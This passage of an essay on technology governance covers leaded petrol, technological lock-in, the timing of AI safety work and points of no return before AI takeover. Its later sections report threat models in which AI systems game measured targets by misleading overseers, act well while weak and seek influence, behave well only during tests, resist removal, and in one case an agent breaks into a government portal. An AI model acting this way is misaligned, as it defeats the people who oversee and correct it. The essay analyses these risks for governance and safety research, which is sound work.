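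Leaded petrol was brought under control partly by science and partly by luck. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged the industry's claim that the lead in people's bodies was natural, and he and his colleagues showed that the level was about 600 times what it had been before industrialisation. But the decisive change for General Motors was the catalytic converter. The company planned to fit converters to its cars to meet a new clean-air law, and lead ruins them. In 1973 American regulators ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol. The lead companies sued and lost, and the United States completed its phase-out in 1995.

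West Germany had limited lead in petrol earlier, in 1972 and 1976, on scientific advice and without much public pressure. Britain, which had Europe's largest additive plant, acted more slowly. The European Community agreed in 1985 that every member state must have unleaded petrol on sale by October 1989. A British campaign about children's health had started the negotiations, but the Germans joined because they wanted catalytic converters to help save their forests. Poorer countries took much longer. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and Algeria became the last to stop in July 2021.

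That was 96 years after the conference, which makes leaded petrol a strong example of the power problem. It is a weaker example of the information problem, since experts had identified the danger before most drivers had used the fuel. It also shows that a technology can look more fixed than it is. A German study included by Needleman and Gee found that the limits in Germany had insignificant costs for the economy, despite predictions of large ones. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. But governments could reverse the technology more easily than its effects, because the damage to children's brains was mostly permanent and lead from exhausts will stay in the soil for centuries.

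### How a technology gets ahead and stays there

Companies with money at stake can keep a technology in place, but a technology can also become hard to change when nobody is defending it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) shows how, using an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers choose at random at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone has a reason to join it. The winning side may be no better than the other, and a small payment to individual drivers won't persuade them to switch.

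His formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer, R and S, who arrive one at a time in random order. R-buyers naturally prefer A and S-buyers prefer B. Both technologies show increasing returns, meaning each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because makers learn from experience. Suppose R-buyers initially value A at 10 and B at 7, S-buyers value A at 7 and B at 10, and each sale adds 1 to that technology's value for all later buyers.

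| Buyer | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 8 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 11 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 12 | 8 | A | 2 |
| 5 | S | 10 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | R | 13 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | R | 14 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 8 | R | 15 | 9 | A | 4 |
| 9 | S | 13 | 12 | A | 5 |

The ninth buyer is the first to choose against their own preference, an S-buyer who prefers B but buys A, and everybody after that buys A too. If S-buyers had by chance outnumbered R-buyers by four early on, everybody would have ended up buying B. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would have persuaded the ninth buyer to choose B, but an S-buyer a hundred buyers later would need more than 101. A technology can therefore become entrenched without any lobbying or deception, and the subsidy needed to change course rises with every sale.

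The winner can also be the worse technology. B might have improved faster than A if enough people had used it, but a buyer who cares only about what each is worth now has no reason to adopt B first. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change the outcome, and that buyers who try to predict each other's choices can make lock-in more likely.

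The economic historian Paul David gave the most famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Offices bought typewriters with the QWERTY layout because typists knew it, and typists learned it because offices had those machines. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments suggesting that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone switched. IIASA, the research institute that issued the first version of Arthur's model, gives a similar account of video recorders, in which VHS beat the technically better Betamax.

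Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both stories. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they argued that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on his layout. VHS tapes could hold a whole film when Betamax tapes could not, and many buyers cared more about that than about picture quality. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that history affects which technology wins, but they doubted that markets often get stuck with a product that people could have known was worse and could have replaced at a reasonable cost. They reasoned that anyone who owns a better product can profit by helping buyers switch, for example by selling it cheaply at first or letting customers try it. Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns either technology, which rules this out.

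Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is persuasive about keyboards, and it is a reason not to assume that an early lead lasts for ever. It has less force against the kind of lock-in that worried Collingridge, because they asked whether buyers were stuck with a worse product. Drivers who bought leaded petrol got fuel that worked well, and most of the harm fell on children who had not chosen it. A company selling a safer fuel could not charge those children for the benefit. Increasing returns can also make a harmful technology more expensive to replace, even if it was the best one for its users.

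### A worked example of acting or waiting

Option value is a reason to wait and entrenchment is a reason to act early, so a government needs a way to weigh them. Suppose it is considering a safety rule for a new technology. The risk is real with probability p, and if it is real and nobody acts, the loss is L. The rule costs C, and adopting it now reduces the loss by a fraction a. If the government waits and the risk is real, there is a probability q that it gets a clear signal in time. If it does, it adopts the rule, which at that stage reduces the loss by a fraction b.

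The expected cost of acting now is C + pL(1 − a), which is the price of the rule plus the loss that remains. The expected cost of waiting is pqC + pL(1 − qb), because the government pays for the rule only if the risk is real and the signal arrives. Waiting is cheaper when

C(1 − pq) > pL(a − qb).

The left side is the spending the government expects to avoid by waiting, and the right side is the protection it expects to lose. In this example, there is a 10% risk of losing 1,000. A rule that costs 20 removes half the loss if adopted now. If the government waits, there is an 80% chance of a signal, after which the rule removes 40%. Acting now costs 20 + 50 = 70 and waiting costs 1.6 + 68 = 69.6, so the two are nearly equal. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

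| Case | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 70 | 69.6 |
| Late action removes 20% of the loss instead of 40% | 70 | 85.6 |
| The chance of a timely signal is 50% instead of 80% | 70 | 81 |
| The rule costs 60 if adopted late, but still 20 if adopted now | 70 | 72.8 |
| The rule costs 40, early or late | 90 | 71.2 |
| The risk is 5% instead of 10% | 45 | 34.8 |

Two people who agree about the size of a danger can therefore disagree about whether to wait, because one of them expects late action to work nearly as well as early action. People who believe influence over AI is declining expect b to be low, or the cost of acting late to be high. People who expect a false alarm set p low, which makes waiting look better even if late action is much weaker.

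The calculation's most important omission is the chance that early action does harm. A rule written too soon might address the wrong danger, protect large companies from smaller rivals or drive work to countries with weaker safeguards. If the expected harm were 5, the total for acting now would be 75, and waiting would be better in the first case. In the second case, acting now would remain better until the expected harm reached 15.6.

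The calculation also assumes that the government cannot recover any of the rule's cost after adopting it. Suppose that if the risk turns out not to be real, the government always learns this in time to repeal the rule and save half its cost. The rule's expected cost then drops from 20 to 11, bringing the total cost of acting now to 61. This applies the reasoning behind Collingridge's advice about machines to laws. Officials similarly relaxed the biologists' rules for recombinant DNA when the feared diseases did not appear.

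There are also options between acting and waiting, such as better monitoring. If monitoring raised the chance of a timely signal from 80% to 95%, the cost of waiting would fall from 69.6 to 63.9, so it would be worth paying up to 5.7 for it. But a signal helps only if people respond. The deaths of the lead workers were a clear signal, yet the companies were selling leaded petrol again after the committee's seven-month study. An estimate of q therefore has to account for the chance that a government sees the evidence and does nothing.

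### The dilemma applied to AI, and how far it holds

Writers who take up the dilemma today usually propose combining early action with room for correction. Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer at UCLA, does so in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), which gives AI as one example of a "weakly defined" technology. The name covers many different activities, so an argument about "AI" can hide large differences in risk, and a rule aimed at all of them may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Developers may also escape the rule by slightly changing what they do.

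Parson suggests that governments examine the risks of high-stakes technologies before there is firm scientific evidence for them, and be willing to intervene early, sometimes by restricting research. Because such rules rest on weak knowledge, officials must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends a similar combination. Parson admits the drawback that some authority would move from elected politicians to technical experts.

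Parson also thinks the dilemma, in its starkest form, makes late control look harder than it is. Collingridge drew mostly on the 1960s and 1970s, and Parson argues that industrial democracies have since controlled many risks from established technologies. Coal power was deeply entrenched in the United States, yet tighter rules helped cut estimated annual deaths from its pollution from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Opponents of pollution often lose the first political fights, but their position improves as the harm becomes more visible and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. In Parson's account, influence over a technology can therefore grow even as the technology spreads.

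Regulators may also know more about a new technology's harms early on than Collingridge suggested. New machines often cause harm in ways scientists already understand, such as by burning fuel or releasing chemicals. Regulators have more trouble when harm arises in a way nobody had recognised or depends on how people use an invention. Parson expects AI to cause more harms that depend on how it is used. If he is right, officials will have to watch how people use AI systems as well as how companies build them.

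Nuclear power, which Collingridge treated as a leading example of the dilemma, has a better safety record than its critics expected in the 1970s. Parson attributes this to backup systems, to trained operators and to the small number of plants, which made precautions easier to enforce. This doesn't rebut the complaint that the plants were slow to build and expensive to abandon, but it suggests that people can control a dangerous technology without fully understanding it if they build in precautions from the start and only a few organisations run it. The largest AI training runs meet the second condition because few companies can afford them, but models that anyone can download and run do not.

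Parson counts delayed control as a success only if the environment has not suddenly collapsed or suffered irreversible damage in the meantime. American regulators let the car industry put millions of dirty cars on the road before making it reduce their emissions, and most people survived the smog. A company can likewise withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and release a better one, but nobody could correct an AI takeover afterward.

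## Why trial and error was rejected, and which work should come first, 2002 to 2022

Societies have learned to handle most dangers by living through them. Bostrom made this point in 2002 with a list that ran from poisonous foods and car accidents to smallpox, Chernobyl and the two world wars. Such disasters happened many times, and people who survived them changed their habits and institutions. He argued that nobody can manage existential risks this way, for reasons that come down to four steps:

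1. To learn from an error, people must survive it with the power to do something different next time.
2. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody in that position, because it either kills everyone or cripples humanity for good.
3. So nobody can use the first such catastrophe to prevent a second.
4. People must therefore foresee the danger and pay for prevention before it arrives.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth follows only if nothing short of the catastrophe will teach people enough in time. Bostrom noted an exception in a footnote, which was that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the risk from large ones. He thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. That was true of AI in 2002 but is less true now. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in 2026 did little damage, but the government is preparing a law in response.

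People can learn more about a large failure from a small one when the two are similar. Meteors of all sizes obey the same physics, so counting small impacts helps predict large ones. An AI agent that breaks into a website while doing its job can reveal a lot about how poorly companies supervise agents, but much less about a system that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Trial and error can work for faults that weak and strong systems share, but Bostrom's argument still applies to faults that appear only once a system is strong enough to resist correction.

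One of Bostrom's examples left almost no room for trial and error. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had no smaller atmospheric fire to learn from, so they had to rely on calculation. Physicists now know that such a fire was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people have to base a decision on what they know when they make it.

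Even if the argument is right, it shows only that prevention is necessary, and prevention may still fail. Bostrom pointed out that people had predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway. One reason he gave is that everybody benefits from a lower risk of extinction, including those who do nothing to reduce it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others.

He also expected democracies to struggle to act before a demonstration of the danger, and he warned against waiting for one "because it might itself be the end". He concluded that powerful states should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that insisted on developing self-replicating machines without safeguards. The generals who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb reasoned in much the same way. A war started over a false alarm kills people, which is far worse than the paperwork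 wasted by an unnecessary reporting rule.

### An alarm that may never ring

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there will be no moment when dangerous AI is clearly on its way. If he is right, someone who accepts Bostrom's argument can't wait for such a moment before starting work.

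Yudkowsky began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough, and a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. He attributed the inaction to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable for everyone at once.

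Yudkowsky expected no event in AI to do the same, because people could dispute every sign. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts close to a breakthrough can also miss it. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One predicted that no program would reach 80 or 90% on a particular test of language understanding, where the best result had been 50 to 60%. A few months later, the best result was about 70%.

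Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which AI researchers' forecasts depended heavily on the wording. They expected machines to be able to do every occupation in 121 years, but every task in only 44. He took this as a sign that people were not really forecasting. A reader replied that the researchers who gave the longer figure had first dated a series of single occupations, and may have chosen a late final date to be consistent with those answers. Even so, the gap is too large to justify much confidence in either number.

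Yudkowsky doubted that institutions would respond well even to good evidence. He called this the "law of continued failure" and argued that a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with nine-digit numbers won't become careful after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers.

Some history supports the opposite view. The thalidomide story and the ozone hole both worked rather like fire alarms, and after each, governments soon agreed to rules that had stalled for years. But in both cases the damage had already begun, and there was still time to limit it. Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that no sign will bring agreement on how close AGI is, has held up well. He predicted that sceptics in the last years before AGI would point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how close AGI is.

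An alarm for AGI would be very useful if one existed. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models funders who want to raise the chance that AGI goes well. In the model, funders who got a short warning and spent 10% of their money over six months did 36% better than funders with no warning. With a year's warning and 20% of their money spent, they did 56% better. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would show AGI was getting near. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion of his proposal, objects that canaries help only if they appear long enough before AGI. They also help only if people have decided beforehand how to respond. A warning shot, meaning a harmful event that people survive, might prompt them to act even without such a plan.

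### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky for years, agreed that AI would eventually deserve a lot of effort but thought most early effort would be wasted. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he imagined people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. They would not know what the problem looked like, and a field founded then would be useless for most of a millennium. He said it makes sense to build a field only shortly before anyone needs it.

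He gave more specific reasons in *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017). He wrote that most improvements in controlling machines and organisations have come from watching real ones misbehave. Engineers look for failures in advance when they design a nuclear plant, but they have a detailed design to examine. Money also grows, so a dollar invested today pays for more analysis later, when analysts will know more. He also expected most failures to be local. If a company loses control of the AI that runs it, its investors lose money, much as they would after a takeover by bad managers, and liability insurance can cover bystanders.

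Hanson thought between ten and a hundred people should keep asking whether the time had come to do more. He feared that a larger effort would be crying wolf. Space enthusiasts, for example, have been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years, and he thought the public might ignore them even when they were right.

Much of Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether progress is "lumpy", meaning that a few large jumps account for most of it. Hanson accepted that people would have to prepare beforehand if AI could go from weak to unstoppable in one sudden jump. Even if the average wait were two centuries, a completely unpredictable jump would have a 0.5% chance of happening next year, which he called "pretty high". But he thought such jumps were rare. Locomotives improved through many small steps, and even the most-cited papers in a field account for a small share of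 all its citations. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022), he asked why anyone who also expected gradual progress would think early work on control was especially valuable.

One answer is in his own 2017 post, where he conceded that design features become entrenched and harder to change. He thought people could still change them if control mattered enough. The history of leaded petrol suggests that they can, but that it may take decades. His claim that failures stay local is also weaker when many firms run copies of the same few models, since one fault could then appear in all of them at once.

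Hanson's estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away now looks too long, since all three timelines that Forethought compared in 2026 are much shorter. If a field takes ten years to build, work would have to start in 2017 to be ready by the earliest of those dates, 2027, and in 2025 to be ready by the next, 2035. Hanson's own rule would therefore have supported building a field at about the time he was arguing against it. His point about concrete systems looks stronger now, because researchers can test ideas about control on models that people use.

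### Ord's division of early and late work

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly argued about whether to work on AI risk early. The philosopher Toby Ord had already asked, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which kinds of work lose value when done early and which gain it. He found one strong reason to wait and four to start.

Ord called the reason to wait nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to stop it. He imagined a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk was more serious, that she had chosen the wrong part of the AI problem, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. She could not have known any of this at the start, but she would have relied less on luck if she had waited.

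Changing direction, which Ord called course setting, is worth more early on. If a community is training specialists for the wrong risk, each year it delays the change leaves more people with the wrong skills.

Self-improvement also brings benefits over time, so a degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end. Ord's idea of self-improvement included organisations becoming more efficient or gaining political influence. He counted only improvements that last and need little upkeep, and thought it especially important for an organisation to reduce its own risk of collapse.

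Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people can be faster, because some recruits will recruit others. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Growth slows once the most interested people have joined. He warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

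Ord's last consideration was serial depth. Some research may have to go through stages in order, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. He was least certain about this consideration, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. If both figures are relative to an hour of later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth at least a hundred hours of research that year. These were rough judgements, not based on data. He also allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was credible, to win academic respect, and to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold together.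 He valued that research mainly for the direction and growth it would bring.

The advice depended on having plenty of time. Ord used a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. He therefore expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away.

### How the advice turned out

For a while, effective altruism, the movement Ord was addressing, grew about as well as he could have hoped. Cook and Corlouer cite an estimate that the money committed to it grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, a more than sixfold increase, and reached roughly $46 billion. Much of it was for other causes, and not all of it was secure. Their October 2022 paper lists the FTX Foundation among the major funders. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation went bankrupt the next month, the kind of collapse that Ord had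 wanted organisations to guard against.

The time available now looks shorter than Ord assumed. If AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, people in 2014 had about 13 years to prepare; if by 2035, about 21. In the first case, someone who spent ten years recruiting and learning would have had three left for research. That makes serial depth more important than Ord thought and leaves early work on growth less time to produce results. At least one reader saw the problem at the time. When the Global Priorities Project cross-posted the essay to a forum, the reader responded "Is it really?" to the line about 25 to 35 years being a long time.

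What Ord said about specific research is harder to judge. A proposal by Taylor and colleagues (2016) is an example of such research from two years later. It asked how to train AI systems so that overseers could assess their actions meaningfully, and how to give a system a goal that would keep it from having too large an impact. The proposal was written around systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, whereas the most widely used systems of the 2020s learned first from large amounts of text. That mismatch fits Ord's warning about nearsightedness. But overseers still need to assess what AI systems do, and training on human judgements, which researchers were trying on small problems by 2017, later became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A tenth seems too low for work like that, though it may be about right for the average project.

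Another early commenter argued that Ord had separated research from growth too sharply, because people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about doing research attract people who like to talk. In 2026 the forum's staff promoted the essay again and polled readers on whether the past decade should have had more community growth at the expense of research. One reader leaned slightly towards yes, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, but was reluctant to second-guess a marked success. Ord returned to the timing of work the same year, in an essay about uncertain AI timelines.

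### Spreading effort over an unknown deadline

Ord's calculation used a single window of 25 to 35 years. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what to do when AI might come much sooner or much later. Almost everyone then thought later was more likely, which seems like a good reason both to prepare for that case and, he noticed, to expect it to get far more attention. Many more people will have time to work on the problem if AI comes late, while only people already at work can help if it comes soon.

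His model assumes we don't know how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that case, the first doubling of effort is about as likely to solve it as the next doubling, which takes twice as much work. The value of one more year of work is then proportional to the probability that we will face the problem, divided by the total work people will do on it before the deadline. The figures below are invented.

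| | AI comes soon | AI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Total work before the deadline | 100 researcher-years | 1,000 researcher-years |
| Relative value of one more year | 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.0020 | 0.8 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0008 |

An extra year spent on the early case, which is less likely, is worth two and a half times as much as one spent on the later case. If a planner could divide all 1,100 years freely, the best split would be proportional to the probabilities, with 220 years for the early case and 880 for the later one. An extra year would then be worth the same in either case.

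Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that, then asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that the soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that work on it was 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the later problem would get ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

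He then tried a second model in which work today attracts more work in the future, as Ord hoped. If effort on each problem grows exponentially, a 1% boost now is still a 1% boost at the deadline, whenever that comes. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. The result was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which slightly favours the later problem.

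Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two and leaned weakly towards more work on the early case. The individual estimates varied so much that the medians deserve little trust. In the first model, everyone's lowest figures give about 0.12 and their highest give 153. The more reliable result is that a small chance of an early deadline can justify a large share of today's effort. He suspected that people would resist this conclusion for fear of looking silly, as someone who spends twenty years preparing for a 1% chance that AI comes soon probably will.

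His 20 years end in 2035. Some people prepared for the early case in 2015, when their colleagues thought it was unlikely, and that now looks like a good decision.

### Whether the present is unusually influential

If influence over the long-run future is at its highest now, people who care about that future should spend their resources now. In 2019, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* reported that many of these people gave the idea a probability above 30%. MacAskill argued there, and in a revised version published in 2022, that it is probably false.

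One of MacAskill's two main arguments is about base rates. If humanity lasts for a million centuries, all with the same population, a person picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of living in the most influential century. Raising that chance to even odds would take evidence about a million times more likely if the person lives in that century than if they don't. He thinks arguments about new technology are not nearly that strong.

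His other, inductive argument is that people have become better able to help the long-run future as their knowledge has grown, so they should expect their successors to do better still. He accepted that the present is unusual in some ways, such as how fast the economy is growing. But the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains that rapid change could also reduce influence by disrupting very long-term plans.

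Ord objected to the base rate in a comment on the 2019 post. He thought MacAskill should not have given every century the same chance, because some events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct or settles permanently on one set of values, later centuries have no such choice left to make. If the chance of such an event is 1% in each century until one happens, the chance that it happens in the first century is 1%, but the chance that it happens in the hundredth is only 0.37%, because it will probably have happened by then. Early centuries therefore start with a higher probability than late ones, and ordinary evidence about AI could be enough to make the present a serious candidate.

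Mogensen, in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticised both arguments and found important ambiguities in what MacAskill meant by an influential time. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* included the complaint that MacAskill gave no figures for how likely the claim was before and after considering the evidence.

For a funder, the present is a good time to spend if it is better than the later times to which the money could realistically be passed on, after allowing for interest and the chance that the money never gets there. The debate asks whether the present is the most influential time in a million centuries, which is a stricter test than a funder needs.

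In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued that reducing a risk is not necessarily more valuable when the risk is greater. If the risk is 20% in every century forever, humanity will probably not last long anyway, so surviving this century would gain it only a few more centuries. In the simplest version of his model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%.

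Cutting the risk by a tenth has enormous value only if the danger will soon pass. If the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% afterwards, Thorstad's formula gives the following values for that cut.

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of the cut, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 200 |
| 10 centuries | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 |

Thorstad thinks the dangerous period probably won't be that short. People who expect superintelligence to settle humanity's future within decades, for better or worse, are in effect relying on the scenario in the first row. If they are wrong about what comes afterwards, the case for acting now rests mostly on people alive today and their near descendants, though it may still be strong.

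### Investing now and giving later

Anyone who doubts that the present is special can invest money instead of spending it now. *Paper summary*, another account of MacAskill's argument, points out that one dollar invested at 5% a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years. The economist Philip Trammell developed this idea into what he calls patient philanthropy. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more good*, he argued that the growth of money and knowledge outweighs the dangers of waiting, such as financial losses or a change in society's values.

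Trammell's case also depends on what other donors do. In Trammell (2021), *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, some donors care about the future as much as the present, and others care about it less. In the simplest version, only the impatient donors spend at first, and only the patient ones spend later. A patient donor has less reason to pay for something today if an impatient donor will pay for it anyway. For AI safety, this reason to wait holds only if there are enough impatient donors to cover the early work.

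Samuel (2021), in *Would you donate to a charity that won't pay out for centuries?*, reported on funds based on this idea and on critics who think it is wrong to save money while people are poor or ill. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagined a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people at once. If the aim is for the money to grow, the recipients can invest it and keep the returns themselves. This objection is stronger against saving for the poor than against saving for AI safety, where the donor wants to wait until someone knows what to fund.

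A deadline is a more serious problem for a donor who waits. A dollar invested at 5% for ten years becomes $1.63. If there is a 40% chance that a point of no return comes first and makes the money useless, its expected value falls to 0.6 × 1.63 = $0.98, so spending the dollar at the start would have been slightly better. This assumes that a dollar does as much good at either time. Better knowledge later would favour waiting, while rising prices or growing opposition would favour spending early.

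Cook and Corlouer built their model to take such deadlines into account. They estimated that funders concerned about AI were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. Earlier work on patient giving had suggested just over 1%. Their own recommendations ranged from about 5% to 35%, depending on how soon AGI was likely and how hard it would be to make safe. If the problem was hard, they recommended about 35% a year for a median arrival date of 2030 and closer to 5% for 2050. They chose many of the inputs by judgement and urged readers to try their own.

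Even in their model, the best plan with a tenth of the money was to save it and let it grow until it could make a real difference. *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction*, a summary of a master's thesis, reports a similar threshold below which a philanthropist should spend nothing.

Cook and Corlouer divided spending between research and influence over the people developing AI, and in most cases the two got roughly equal shares in the 2020s. After 2030, spending on influence fell faster than spending on research. They thought the likely reason was that each dollar buys less influence as more groups compete to shape AI development. A donor who waits for better information may still be able to afford research but no longer be able to afford access to companies and governments.

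## Losing influence before any AI takeover, 2019 to 2025

A donor who waits too long to seek access to AI companies can lose influence long before any AI system takes control. Between 2019 and 2025, several researchers argued that everyone could likewise lose the power to prevent an AI takeover long before it happened. They focused more on when people would lose that power than on when AI would take over, and they disagreed about whether the loss would be sudden or take decades.

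### Good numbers and weak correction

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) started from the fact that it is easier to train an AI system to improve a number than to achieve what the number is meant to measure. For example, police want to reduce crime, but a system they reward for reducing *reported* crime might score better by discouraging victims from reporting crimes.

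He expected such systems to work well at first, because the easiest way to improve a number is often to do what people wanted. As the systems get better, they find more ways to improve it by misleading people. People notice some of these tricks and add new measures and rules. Eventually the checking becomes too complicated for people to do without AI, and they train the checking AI in the same way. Profits and satisfaction ratings keep rising, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A country that slows down on its own falls behind its rivals.

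Christiano also described a more sudden danger. Training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence and behave well while they are weak, because good behaviour leads people to use them more widely. A war or a large cyberattack might then cause many of them to fail at once.

Some readers, including a journalist at Vox, thought Christiano was predicting a world in which people became irrelevant without violence. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that systems like these would end up controlling the armed forces. Christiano agreed that a takeover by force might follow within about a year, but he thought people would have lost their chance to act by then, and he called the earlier period "the last moments where we could have actually done something". He expected people to solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe, so he did not think this future was the most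 likely one.

Shulman doubted that partial control could last. If AI systems were still fairly trustworthy, people would immediately use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to undo delegating their work to AI. He imagined the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees doing almost everything that got done in the world. Nobody else could do all that work, and the AI employees would not want to go and could stop anyone who tried to get rid of them. People can become attached to much weaker systems. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying users because so many people liked it.

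### Kokotajlo's three scenarios

In 2020, Kokotajlo wrote about the point of no return with career planning in mind. People who expected AI takeover soon were avoiding careers that took many years to produce results. He thought they should plan around the point of no return instead, because it might come years before takeover.

In one scenario, a company has built an AI agent that outperforms people but has not released it, because nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Rivals are about to finish similar agents, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The rivals release theirs, and the company's only defence is its own agent, which it can't trust either. From then on nobody can stop the agents, even though they may take years to conquer the world.

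Another example is his scenario in which profitable AI has made political opposition to a slowdown too strong to overcome. AI's abilities are also improving much faster than the methods for making it safe, so people regret not having done more safety research and not having built a political movement.

In the last example, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise. Political factions with plenty of money and data use it so effectively that every subject becomes partisan, and nobody can get governments or AI companies to take AI risk seriously. People who worry about AI might also fall out with each other or become worse at judging what is true.

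These futures call for different early work. An agreement between rival companies would help in the first, but would do nothing to protect public debate from persuasion tools. Kokotajlo's story about profitable AI suggests building a political movement, but when a reader asked what sort he meant, he replied that starting one could easily do more harm than good. He thought a public movement was necessary only against massive organised opposition, and that until then it was better to persuade officials directly than to risk making AI a partisan issue. The reader answered that companies could pay for more lobbying. Kokotajlo's position is also in tension with his own scenario, in which waiting for the opposition to organise means acting too late.

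### Whether there is a single date

Another reader objected that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do, and compared it to catching a falling ball. If a net can stop a ball moving at up to 49 metres per second, the catcher has five seconds to use it after the ball is dropped, ignoring air resistance. A net that can stop a ball at twice that speed gives the catcher ten seconds. So the catcher can't work out the deadline before choosing a net.

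The reader expected influence over AI to decline through many small losses, with no single event that people could later identify as the moment everything went wrong. Some might have been lost when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside all his other work to focus on the problem.

Kokotajlo replied that he had meant the time when a particular group loses most of its *remaining* influence, whatever it had lost before. He had also conceded in his original post that the loss might take several years and might already have begun, but only briefly, near the end. The critic thought this should have been the main point.

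A date is still useful to someone deciding whether to start a six-year degree, but it is misleading if people assume their work will be equally valuable until then. If the value of an hour's work falls by 20% a year, for example, an hour four years from now is worth only 41% as much as an hour now, even though no deadline has passed. Another reader pointed out, however, that people will know more later.

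### Lock-in through AI

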